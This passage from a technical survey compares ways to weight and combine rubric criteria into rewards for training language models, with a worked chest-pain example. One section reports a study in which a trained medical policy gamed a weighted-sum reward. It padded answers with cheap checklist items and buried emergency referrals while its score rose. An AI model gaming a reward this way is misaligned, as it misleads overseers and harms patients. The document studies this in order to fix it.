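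Value theorists object to AHP because it asks how important criteria are without stating their ranges, and because it can reverse rankings. In its usual form, AHP scores options relative to each other, so their scores on each criterion sum to 1. Suppose answer X rates 1 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, answer Y rates 3 and 2, and the two criteria have equal weights. Y wins by 0.52 to 0.48. If we add an exact copy of Y, X scores 0.35 and each Y scores 0.33, so X now wins although neither answer has changed. AHP's defenders do not regard this as an error. Vargas, in *Comparison of Three Multicriteria Decision Making Theories*, attributes it to a difference in premises, since AHP does not assume that rankings must survive a change in the options. The effect would be serious in training, where a policy often produces several similar answers to one prompt. A rubric can prevent these reversals by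 taking its weights from AHP but scoring each answer on its own.

The best-worst method needs fewer comparisons than AHP. The expert picks the most and least important criteria, then compares the most important with each of the others and each of the others with the least important. The weights are those that minimise the largest mismatch with the expert's ratios. A newer version uses trade-offs instead of importance ratios, so the weights again take account of each criterion's range. Sun and colleagues found that this version reduced a bias in the ordinary trade-off procedure.

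| Procedure | What the expert judges | Judgments for 11 criteria | States a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Importance on a fixed scale | 11 | No |
| SMART | Importance relative to the least important criterion | 10 | No |
| Swing weighting | Value of each improvement relative to the largest | 10, after a ranking | Yes |
| Trade-off | Points of indifference between two options | 10, after a ranking | Yes |
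| AHP | Importance ratio for every pair | 55 | No |
| Best-worst | Importance ratios to the top and bottom criteria | 19 | Only in the trade-off version |

With 150 criteria, the average in BankerToolBench, AHP would take 11,175 comparisons and the best-worst method 297.

### Swing weighting the chest-pain rubric

To apply swing weighting to the chest-pain rubric, we start from the worst possible answer. It does not urge emergency care or name any warning signs, asks nothing about medicines, is full of jargon and recommends an unsafe dose. An analyst asks a physician which of these faults they would correct if they could correct only one. The values below are invented, and the last column rescales them so that emergency care keeps its 10 points.

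| Criterion | Original points | Value of the swing | New points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −5 | 90 | −9 |
| Names warning signs | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Asks about medicines | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |

Answer A, which only urges emergency care, now scores 10/14 = 0.71 under HealthBench's rule. Answer B, with the three lesser merits, scores 0.29. Answer C, which adds the unsafe dose to answer A, falls to 0.07, and answer D still scores 1. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, A's advantage would be 0.54 and B's −0.64, so training would favor A over B. Under the original points, both advantages were −0.23.

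The physician has also valued the merits and the fault on a single scale, because removing an unsafe dose is a swing like any other. The analyst should then check the ranking that these values produce. B scores higher than C, so the physician apparently prefers an answer that never mentions an ambulance to one that does but also recommends an unsafe dose. If the physician disagrees, the swing for the unsafe dose must be worth less than 60, because C scores higher only if the 100 points for mentioning an ambulance exceed the 40 points for B's three merits plus the value of avoiding the dose. Direct rating allows the same check, but rubric writers rarely make it.

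### The range of a yes-or-no criterion

The expert has to picture both an answer that meets the criterion and one that doesn't, even when those are the only two levels and the range seems obvious. Morton treats his house-buyer's wish for character as a two-level criterion. Such a criterion is simpler than a graded one, for which the expert must also say how much each intermediate level is worth.

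An answer can fail the criterion "urges emergency care" by not mentioning it, by suggesting a doctor's visit next week, or by assuring the patient that nothing is wrong. Correcting the false reassurance is worth much more than correcting the omission. With a vague criterion such as "communicates well", the worst answer could be anything from one with a single long sentence to gibberish. If one physician gives the criterion 3 points and another gives it 8, they may fully agree about the value of clear writing but have different bad answers in mind.

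The judge also has to draw the line between passing and failing where the expert imagined it. Suppose a physician gives "names warning signs" a weight of 25 while picturing a list of five signs. If the judge accepts a single sign, the policy can get the full 25 with only a fraction of the improvement the physician had in mind. Changing the criterion to "names at least three of these five signs" fixes the boundary, though failing answers can still name anywhere from zero to two signs.

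When every answer meets a yes-or-no criterion, its contribution cancels within the GRPO group, so we don't need to lower its weight as the car-safety example might suggest. The harder problem is that failures can become milder during training. Early on, an answer that fails the emergency criterion may ignore the danger completely, while a later one may include the advice "seek medical attention soon". Both fail the criterion, which is still worth 10 points even though the swing from failing to meeting it is now smaller.

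### Letting a language model compare the criteria

*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes an application of AHP in which researchers asked a language model how much more important one criterion was than another. *Not All Criteria Matter* develops this idea into importance-aware criteria weighting (ICW) for rubrics. Given the prompt and the whole rubric, a model picks the more important of two criteria, without giving a ratio. ICW presents every pair in both orders and counts a preference only if the two choices agree. A preferred criterion gets a fixed ratio $\alpha$ over the other, and all other pairs get a ratio of 1.

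The weights come from the principal eigenvector of the pairwise comparison matrix, as in AHP. If the consistency ratio is too high, the model compares all the pairs again, given its earlier verdicts and reasons. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent. In the experiments, the model could repeat the comparisons only once.

The researchers tested ICW on six sets of paired answers with known preferences, using the same criteria and verdicts for every weighting method. The largest gain over uniform weights was on a test of following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 0.720 to 0.762, an increase of 4.2 percentage points, or 5.79% in relative terms. On the other five sets, the gains were between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points.

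Breaking the task into pairs seems to matter. When the model compared all pairs in a single query, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below uniform weighting. Asking a model to state the weights directly also did worse than uniform weighting on two of the six benchmarks. But a method that ignores importance and only reduces the weight of overlapping criteria came within 0.3 points of ICW on two benchmarks, so some of the benefit of weighting may come from removing double counting. The researchers also chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which could make the results look better than they should. Still, every value of $\alpha$ they tried from 2 upwards beat the best rival on average across four benchmarks.

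ICW also did well when the team used GRPO and model-written rubrics to train three small Qwen models on prompts from real conversations. The 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with uniform weights and to 23.5% with ICW. Qwen3-4B's rose from 42.1% to 43.7% with uniform weights and to 46.4% with ICW. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the importance labels had slightly improved the result. ICW's consistent lead over uniform weights is better evidence that weights can help in training, but it comes from general chat, not medicine.

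A value theorist would still object that the model judges importance without considering the criteria's ranges, and that the researchers, rather than the model or an expert, choose $\alpha$, the size of every preference. If the model puts the chest-pain rubric's four merits in a strict order, the eigenvector makes each weight $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times the next. Answer B then beats answer A by 0.61 to 0.39 when $\alpha = 2$, but A wins by 0.53 to 0.47 when $\alpha = 4$. With 11 strictly ordered criteria, the top one would outweigh all the others together only if $\alpha$ were above about 45.

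The paper acknowledges that the model may lack the knowledge to judge the importance of criteria in specialised fields such as healthcare, and suggests adding comparisons from experts. It also notes that the number of queries grows with the square of the number of criteria. A rubric with 11 criteria takes 110 queries per round. With GPT-4.1, the average input per prompt ranged from about 40,000 to 186,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

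### The cost of asking experts

The main objection to careful elicitation is the time it takes. The British guidance advises setting aside at least half a day for all but the simplest workshop and using a trained facilitator. That is reasonable for a company choosing a factory site, but a rubric may apply to only one prompt. At an hour each, HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics would take 5,000 hours, or about 19 hours for each of its 262 physicians. That is a lot of work but conceivable for a major benchmark. Spending an hour on each of the 40,000 training prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* would not be feasible.

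One reply is to weight categories instead of individual criteria. A panel could hold one session on emergencies and another on medication questions, and set a weight for each category of criterion. It could then divide each weight among that category's criteria in a particular rubric, so that a topic would not gain influence merely because someone wrote more criteria about it. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a seven-part rubric for financial work, has default weights for each class of task, but it describes them as informed by practitioners rather than derived from data, and it uses equal weights for its headline scores. The weakness of this approach is that the difference between meeting and missing a category's criteria matters more in some prompts than in others. For example, asking about medicines is a minor courtesy in one conversation and could prevent a fatal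 drug interaction in another.

Experts can also provide just a ranking. Rank-order centroid weights, for which *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) gives the formula, assign the criterion ranked $r$ out of $K$ a weight of

$$w_r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=r}^{K}\frac{1}{h}$$

Centroid weights are the average of all sets of weights that agree with the ranking. For four criteria, the weights are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, so answer A beats answer B by 0.52 to 0.48. The physician only ranked the criteria, so this narrow win comes from the formula. With 11 criteria, the top one gets only 0.27. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, notes that centroid weights tend to favor the highest-ranked criterion and do less well when the true weights are fairly even. He reports that letting people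 indicate the size of the gaps between ranks can improve the weights considerably. In one such procedure, people sort cards naming the criteria and insert blank cards wherever the gap is large.

*Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) compared ratio judgments, rankings and equal weights in simulations where people's judgments contained random errors. Ratio judgments did better than rankings when the errors were small or moderate, and equally well when they were large. Both were always substantially better than equal weights. The study concludes that ratios are usually worth the extra effort, and that rankings are a good substitute when time is short. But the simulated errors were unbiased, and experts whose judgments lean consistently in one direction would give worse weights than these results suggest.

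Experts can also choose between whole answers, and analysts can keep every set of weights that agrees with their choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people who had compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, using at most four earlier comparisons from each person. For two of the 80, no set of weights fitted their choices. For the rest, the method settled 110 more of the 4,847 new comparisons than a rule that picks a winner only when one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Of the 106 newly settled cases in which the person had a clear overall preference, the method got 16 (15%) wrong, compared with 0.7% for the stricter rule. A handful of choices is easy to collect, but it leaves most conflicts between criteria unresolved and is much less reliable on the few it settles.

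## The case for weights that follow data and training

The third view treats elicited weights as a starting point, because a criterion's effect in training also depends on how well the judge recognises it and whether the policy's answers still differ on it. A physician who fills in a rubric before training knows neither. The stated weights may also be rough guesses. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* compared experts' weights in a set of human-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The correlation averaged about 0.2 and was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison.

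### Fitting weights to preferences

One remedy is to collect verdicts on whole answers and look for weights that reproduce them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, does this with a hinge loss. For each pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(b) - R(a)\big)$$

where $R$ is the total reward, made up of the weighted rules and the score from a general reward model. The loss is zero once $a$ leads by at least 1. If the general reward model puts $b$ ahead by 2, the rules must put $a$ ahead by 3. The right weights therefore depend on what else is in the reward, which an expert rating importance has no way of knowing. The target ranking comes from a written content policy, so the fitting adjusts the sizes of the weights without deciding which answers are better.

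*EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce writing, fits its weights to human preferences. On held-out queries, a single set of weights for all tasks agreed with people's choices 85.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.1% with separate weights for each category of task, and to 89.0% with separate weights for each task. Pooling criteria across prompts is the obvious response to the shortage of graded answers that Dawes's rule implies, but here full pooling lowered agreement by about four percentage points compared with weighting each task separately.

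Preference data are least informative about rare faults. *ENCORE* (2025), a method for weighting safety rules, shows why rules that are close to random guessing gain little weight. The derivative of its loss with respect to a rule's weight is a sum over pairs of answers. Each term contains the difference between the rule's scores for the two answers, so a pair with equal scores adds nothing. If only a few pairs involve an unsafe dose, they barely constrain the weight for that fault, however dangerous it is.

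### How the judge changes a weight

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan and colleagues, November 2026) gives a formula for the judge's part in a criterion's influence. Let $m_k$ be the judge's average score on criterion $k$ for answers that truly meet it, and let $u_k$ be its average score for answers that don't. The reward gain is the gap between the two:

$$\Delta_k = m_k - u_k$$

The criterion's effective weight is $w_k\Delta_k$. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gap $\Delta_k$ is the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the answers that urge emergency care but also 50% of those that only hint at it or leave it out. The gap is then 0.4, so a weight of 10 counts for 4.0. If the gap for naming warning signs is 0.9, a weight of 5 counts for 4.5. The policy therefore gains slightly more by naming warning signs,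 even though the physician thought urging emergency care was twice as important.

The researchers measured these gaps on PointRubric, a dataset with correct labels for every criterion. With yes-or-no verdicts from Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gaps averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Each gap is based on only a few answers, so part of that spread is noise.

Rankings got worse when the researchers used the correct labels to apply the natural fix, which is to divide each criterion's scores by its gap so that all criteria have the same gain. With Mistral-7B's raw scores, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95% on another dataset.

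The right order in these tests is the number of criteria met, which favors equal weights by construction. A perfect judge with equal weights would rank every group correctly. Equalising the gains therefore failed under conditions that should have suited it, which makes the result more convincing. The explanation is noise. The difference between two answers' rewards splits exactly into three parts:

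$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ reflects how many more criteria answer $i$ meets than answer $j$, $G_{ij}$ comes from the unequal gains, and $E_{ij}$ is the judge's remaining error. Dividing by the gap removes $G_{ij}$ but magnifies the errors on the criteria the judge handles worst. For example, a gap of 0.4 multiplies those errors by 2.5.

The paper's own method, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores instead. Each score is a log-odds, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For each prompt, the method pools the scores of all answers on all criteria, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. It then replaces any score outside the range between the medians with the nearer median and averages the results, using weights if there are any. If the medians are −5 and 8, a score of 25 becomes 8, and two answers' scores on any criterion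 can differ by at most 13 before weighting.

Clipping raised one accuracy from 75.30% to 77.22% and the other from 36.99% to 42.12%. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, three times per method. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a separate writing test, before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped ones. They did not train on plain yes-or-no verdicts, which most rubric rewards use and which have no extreme values to clip.

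A further test compared equal, official and learned weights, and found little difference between official and equal weights. The test favours official weights because its target was the benchmark's official total, which counts hard criteria three times as much as soft ones. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, official weights still beat equal weights in four, lost in four and tied in two. Their largest loss was 0.96 percentage points, which is five groups out of the roughly 520 implied by the percentages.

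Learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten combinations, by up to 5.2 points. They came from a 609-parameter network that took the judge's scores and each criterion's type as input and was trained on the official ranking with OpenAI's hinge loss. The official weights were therefore not the best way to recover even the official ranking when the judge was imperfect. The test involved no human preferences, so it can't show whether the learned weights are closer to what people want.

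### Moving weight to criteria that separate answers

The effect of a weight also depends on the policy, because a criterion cancels out under GRPO when all the policy's answers to a prompt score the same on it. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from two untrained open models on 1,300 prompts and found that 45% to 51% of the rubric weight was on such criteria. High-weight criteria were as likely as the rest to cancel out.

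Their method, POW3R, developed at Scale AI, multiplies each expert weight by a factor that depends on how much the current answers differ. If a share $p_j$ of the answers to a prompt meet criterion $j$, the factor moves towards

$$\hat\alpha_j = \text{clip}\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\Big), \qquad g_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)+\epsilon}$$

where $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $g$ in the criterion's category and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The spread $g_j$ is largest when half the answers pass. Factors start at 1 and move a fifth of the way to their target after each pass through the training prompts. POW3R then rescales the weights so that every category contributes the same total.

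Taking weight off uninformative criteria has less effect than one might expect from the 45% to 51% figure. In a rubric with one category, it multiplies all the remaining reward differences by the same number, which GRPO then divides out. The method has a real effect when it changes the balance among criteria that separate the answers, and when it restores influence to informative criteria in categories where most of the others are uninformative.

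The researchers trained three small text models on HealthBench's English prompts and tested them on 500 hard ones, scored with the benchmark's original points.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed points | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

Part of the gain over fixed points comes from equalising the categories, before any adaptation. POW3R was best in 24 of 30 comparisons across these tests and others on questions about images.

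Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached given scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps, but the reweighting they describe can't easily explain this. In their example, POW3R reached a score of 46 by step 83, while the equal-category reward took 332 steps. The image dataset has 8,000 training prompts, and 83 steps at the stated batch settings cover at most 2,656 of them. All the factors should therefore still have been 1 at that point, which makes the two rewards identical. Either the runs updated the factors sooner than the paper describes, or the early lead has another cause.

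POW3R also preserves the experts' weights only within categories, and it gives each category an equal share of the total. Suppose emergency care and warning signs count as completeness, the question about medicines as context awareness, plain language as communication and the unsafe dose as accuracy. POW3R turns faults into merits for training, so both answers earn the full accuracy share by avoiding the unsafe dose. Answer A, which otherwise only urges emergency care, gets 0.42. Answer B, which has the three lesser merits, gets 0.83. The two tied under the physician's points, and the difference comes entirely from the equal category shares.

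### Treating criteria as exam questions

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, abandon the weighted sum. Exam designers use item response theory to infer a candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Rubric Response Theory (RRT) treats each answer as a candidate and each criterion as a question. The probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

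$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps updating it on new verdicts. The reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts $G_j$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail):

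$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \Big[\sum_j \log P_j(z)^{G_j}\big(1-P_j(z)\big)^{1-G_j} - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]$$

The last term is a prior that keeps estimates near zero. The expert's points appear nowhere in the formula.

Suppose a rubric has only two criteria, emergency care and plain language, both with a discrimination of 1, and $\sigma = 1$. If emergency care has difficulty 2 and plain language 0, an answer that meets only the first gets 0.62 and an answer that meets only the second gets 0.43, because passing a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality. Once the policy has learned to urge emergency care and its difficulty has fallen to −2, the same answers get −0.43 and −0.62. The answer that omits emergency care still scores lower, but now because it failed an easy criterion. If an answer had a 90% chance of passing a criterion, failing it moves the estimate nine times as strongly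 as passing it.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge, RRT met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than ordinary GRPO on average over four datasets, and 0.8 points more than POW3R. On two other policies it was about level with ordinary GRPO. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference of 0.8 points is weak evidence. RRT more clearly reduces the cost of judging, because it can estimate which criteria would reveal most about the current answers and send only those to the judge. With half the criteria judged, average scores stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging.

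In the model, all criteria reflect one underlying quality. This assumption is plausible for a science question where each criterion checks a step of the same argument, but less so when a longer answer covers more warning signs but is harder to read. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with such trade-offs may need a model with several underlying qualities.

### Dropping criteria the judge can't score consistently

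A judge that decides at random will pass about half the answers, which is exactly the pattern that earns a criterion the largest factor in POW3R. A single verdict per answer can't distinguish this noise from a real difference. *RAR²*, published by Tencent's Hunyuan team with three universities, therefore has the judge grade each answer five times on every criterion. If $q$ is the chance that the judge passes a particular answer, the variance of a single verdict $v$ is

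$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first term measures stable differences between answers and the second measures the judge's inconsistency. When the method averages $K$ verdicts, the share of variance due to stable differences is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. With five verdicts, a correlation of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.83, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.36. The method fits a beta-binomial model to the counts of passes and drops the criterion for that group of answers if the probability that $\rho_K$ is at least one half falls below 0.55. The remaining criteria keep their original points.

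The reliability filter did better than both fixed weights and POW3R on all five test sets. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 46.2 with fixed weights, 47.7 with POW3R and 49.7 with the filter. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 69.7, 72.0 and 74.3. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the filtered policy's answer to the fixed-weight policy's in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs, with 19 ties. These preferences are better evidence than the rubric scores because they don't depend on the judge.

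The method is sensitive to its threshold. On HealthBench, raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 removed about a quarter of the criteria and lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 44.6, below the result with no filter. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that makes the same mistake five times passes the filter. Making the judge deterministic improved its consistency but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

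### The risk to rare safety criteria

The main objection to adaptive weights is that few answers may meet a vital criterion, or it may be hard for the judge to assess. With POW3R, for example, suppose that three criteria share a category and that, of 16 answers, none urges emergency care, half name warning signs and all ask about medicines.

| Criterion | Expert points | Answers that meet it | Factor after many updates | Training weight |
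|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | 10 | 0 of 16 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| Names warning signs | 5 | 8 of 16 | 1.50 | 7.5 |
| Asks about medicines | 3 | 16 of 16 | 0.67 | 2.0 |

Emergency care now counts for less than the warning signs. A defender can reply that this does no harm while no answer urges emergency care, since the criterion then has no effect on training. Once one answer in 16 does, the target factor for emergency care rises to 0.94. But the factor moves only a fifth of the way toward its target at a time, so the first answers to get it right receive less reward than the physician intended. Because the factor must stay between 0.67 and 1.5, a criterion originally worth more than 2.24 times as much as another in its category always keeps the higher weight.

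The reliability filter has the most direct safeguard. It keeps criteria worth at least 8 points in either direction, however inconsistent the judge's verdicts, and criteria with too little evidence. Its test also doesn't depend on how often answers pass, so a criterion for a rare fault stays in the reward if the judge identifies the fault consistently. In the chest-pain rubric, the 8-point threshold protects the criterion for emergency care, at 10 points, but not the one for the unsafe dose, at −5. It would protect both after the swing weighting in the previous section, which moved the dose to −9. The threshold therefore protects the criterion for a dangerous fault only if an expert has already given it a large enough weight.

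RRT has no comparable protection. It heavily penalises an unexpected failure on an easy criterion, which helps once the policy usually urges emergency care. But if meeting a safety criterion is only weakly related to performance on the others, the criterion will have low discrimination and hardly affect the reward. When trainers have the judge check only half the criteria, it may skip the safety criterion.

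Critics also object that an adaptive reward no longer shows what the experts asked for. A physician can read "10 points for urging emergency care" and dispute it, but can't review a factor that differs between prompts and changes during training. Supporters answer that fixed points don't describe the real reward either, because the judge's gaps have already altered them. Tyagi and colleagues and *RAR²* return to the full rubric and its original points for testing, so the experts' standard is still the measure of success.

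That measure is still a weighted total, so it can rise while a policy gets worse on one vital criterion. Tyagi and colleagues partly address this by reporting the share of answers that meet every required criterion. On the image questions, POW3R raised that share for all three policies. For the smaller Qwen model, it rose from 17.9% with fixed points to 20.2%. On HealthBench, where the equivalent is the share of answers with a perfect score, POW3R ranked first for only one of the three policies, and no method exceeded 5.4%.

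## The case against adding up points

Better weights can break the tie between answer A, which only urges emergency care, and answer B, which offers the three lesser merits. But points in a sum are still interchangeable, and critics of addition want a rule under which they are not. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices, so such a rule could be used with any weighting method.

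### How heavy an essential criterion has to be

Suppose an essential criterion is worth $W$ points and the minor criteria are worth $T$ points in total. The worst answer that meets the essential criterion scores $W$, and the best answer that fails it scores $T$. An answer that meets the essential criterion is therefore guaranteed to outscore one that fails it only if $W > T$. In the chest-pain rubric both are 10, so A and B tie. Raising emergency care to 11 points would be enough to prevent this.

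In a longer rubric, an essential criterion needs a much larger weight to outweigh the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of this problem in medical training, describes a rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria total 233 points, and listing the urgent warning signs is worth 10 of them. That criterion would need more than 223 points to outweigh the others combined. Ranking several essential criteria is harder, because each must outweigh all the criteria below it combined. For 11 yes-or-no criteria in strict order, the smallest whole-number weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, whereas HealthBench's weights stop at 10.

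Such weights also weaken the training signal from the rest of the rubric. If a rubric has ten minor criteria worth 1 point each and an essential one worth 11, and each answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, the essential criterion accounts for 92% of the variance in rewards. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, meeting one more minor criterion raises an answer's advantage by only 0.17, compared with 0.63 if every answer met the essential criterion. If no answer in the group meets the essential criterion, its 11 points have no effect.

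### Why training goes after the easy points

Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$ and all weights are positive. Each criterion pays a fixed rate however hard it is. A reminder to stay hydrated earns as much as a correct decision about urgency if the two have the same weight, but the policy can produce the reminder almost for free. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as an argument about the objective rather than a proof of what the training algorithm will do.

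The researchers checked the reward's incentives before training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase. An answer could therefore omit the key recommendation, name one more checklist item and gain about 6 points.

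They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, using three random seeds, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in text.

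The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures. It agrees with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's agreement measure). Scores from GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, were lower overall but also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4.

### Grouping criteria so that all must hold

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups before training and pays for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

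$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is the sum of their absolute weights, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, complying with a criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that the answer complies with the rest of the group. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, a condition under which the answer gets no credit for the group, whatever else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

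The choice of groups can reverse the ranking of A and B. If one group in the chest-pain rubric contains emergency care and avoiding the unsafe dose, and the other contains the three lesser merits, A scores 15/25 = 0.60 and B scores 0.40. If the warning signs move into the first group, A fails both groups and scores 0, while B scores 0.20 for asking about medicines and using plain language.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three seeds.

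| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Original criteria in ProRubric's groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating from the full checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
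| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. The optimiser and prompts were also unchanged, so this is good evidence that adding up points causes some of the loss. Answer length doesn't explain the loss, because halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and barely helped. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than two points.

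Partial credit within groups did as well as ProRubric, and so did implicit aggregation, which uses a single overall rating, so the table doesn't show that an all-or-nothing rule is best. None of these rewards comes from having the judge score each criterion separately and adding up the results.

The tripled weights were also too small to test whether a heavy enough criterion would work. The researchers tripled the weights of the 13.5% of criteria tagged as critical and removed points for formatting and duplicates. If the criteria started with similar weights, the critical ones together had only about 38% of the points afterwards, so the minor criteria could still outweigh them.

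The last row complicates the case against addition. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, recovered almost as much as regrouping did. This criterion's weight was between a fifth and a half of all the original points, and it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. But the reward was still a sum, so part of the problem was a missing criterion.

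ProRubric also left appropriateness well below the untrained model's 54.1. Fine-tuning the model on example answers, without reinforcement learning, reached 66.3 and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, although it lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 5.1 points. With ProRubric, an answer can still make up for failing one group by passing others. In the car-accident rubric, the group for recognising an emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it and passes the other three groups scores 0.75, while an answer that passes only that group scores 0.25.

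The effect also varies by subject. On a different set of appropriateness criteria, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria helped only slightly, and most of ProRubric's 7.5-point gain over the weighted sum depended on rewriting them as well.

### Vetoes, thresholds and strict order

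Decision analysts call a rule non-compensatory if strength on one criterion can't make up for weakness on another. A conjunctive rule sets a minimum for every criterion and rejects any option that misses one. A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if they tie. Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy developed from the 1960s, can include a veto, which prevents an option from counting as at least as good as another if it is far worse on any single criterion.

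A lexicographic rule ranks A above B if emergency care comes before the lesser merits. A physician must also decide whether an unsafe dose is worse than a missing referral, since that determines the order of B and answer C, which urges emergency care but recommends the dose. The rule works best with yes-or-no verdicts, which often tie and so let the next criterion count. With graded scores, a difference of 0.91 to 0.90 on the first criterion would decide the ranking, even if it were only noise in the judge's scoring. Value theorists would add that people rarely want strict priority, because it lets the smallest gain on a higher criterion justify any loss on lower ones.

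Minimum thresholds are easier to use in training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, mark some criteria as essential for a model that answers questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on all the criteria. Each answer is scored relative to the others in its group, so one slightly behind the best on two essential criteria can also get zero. The model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 visual benchmarks than one trained only on whether the final answer was right, but the two rewards differ in their criteria as well as their formula.

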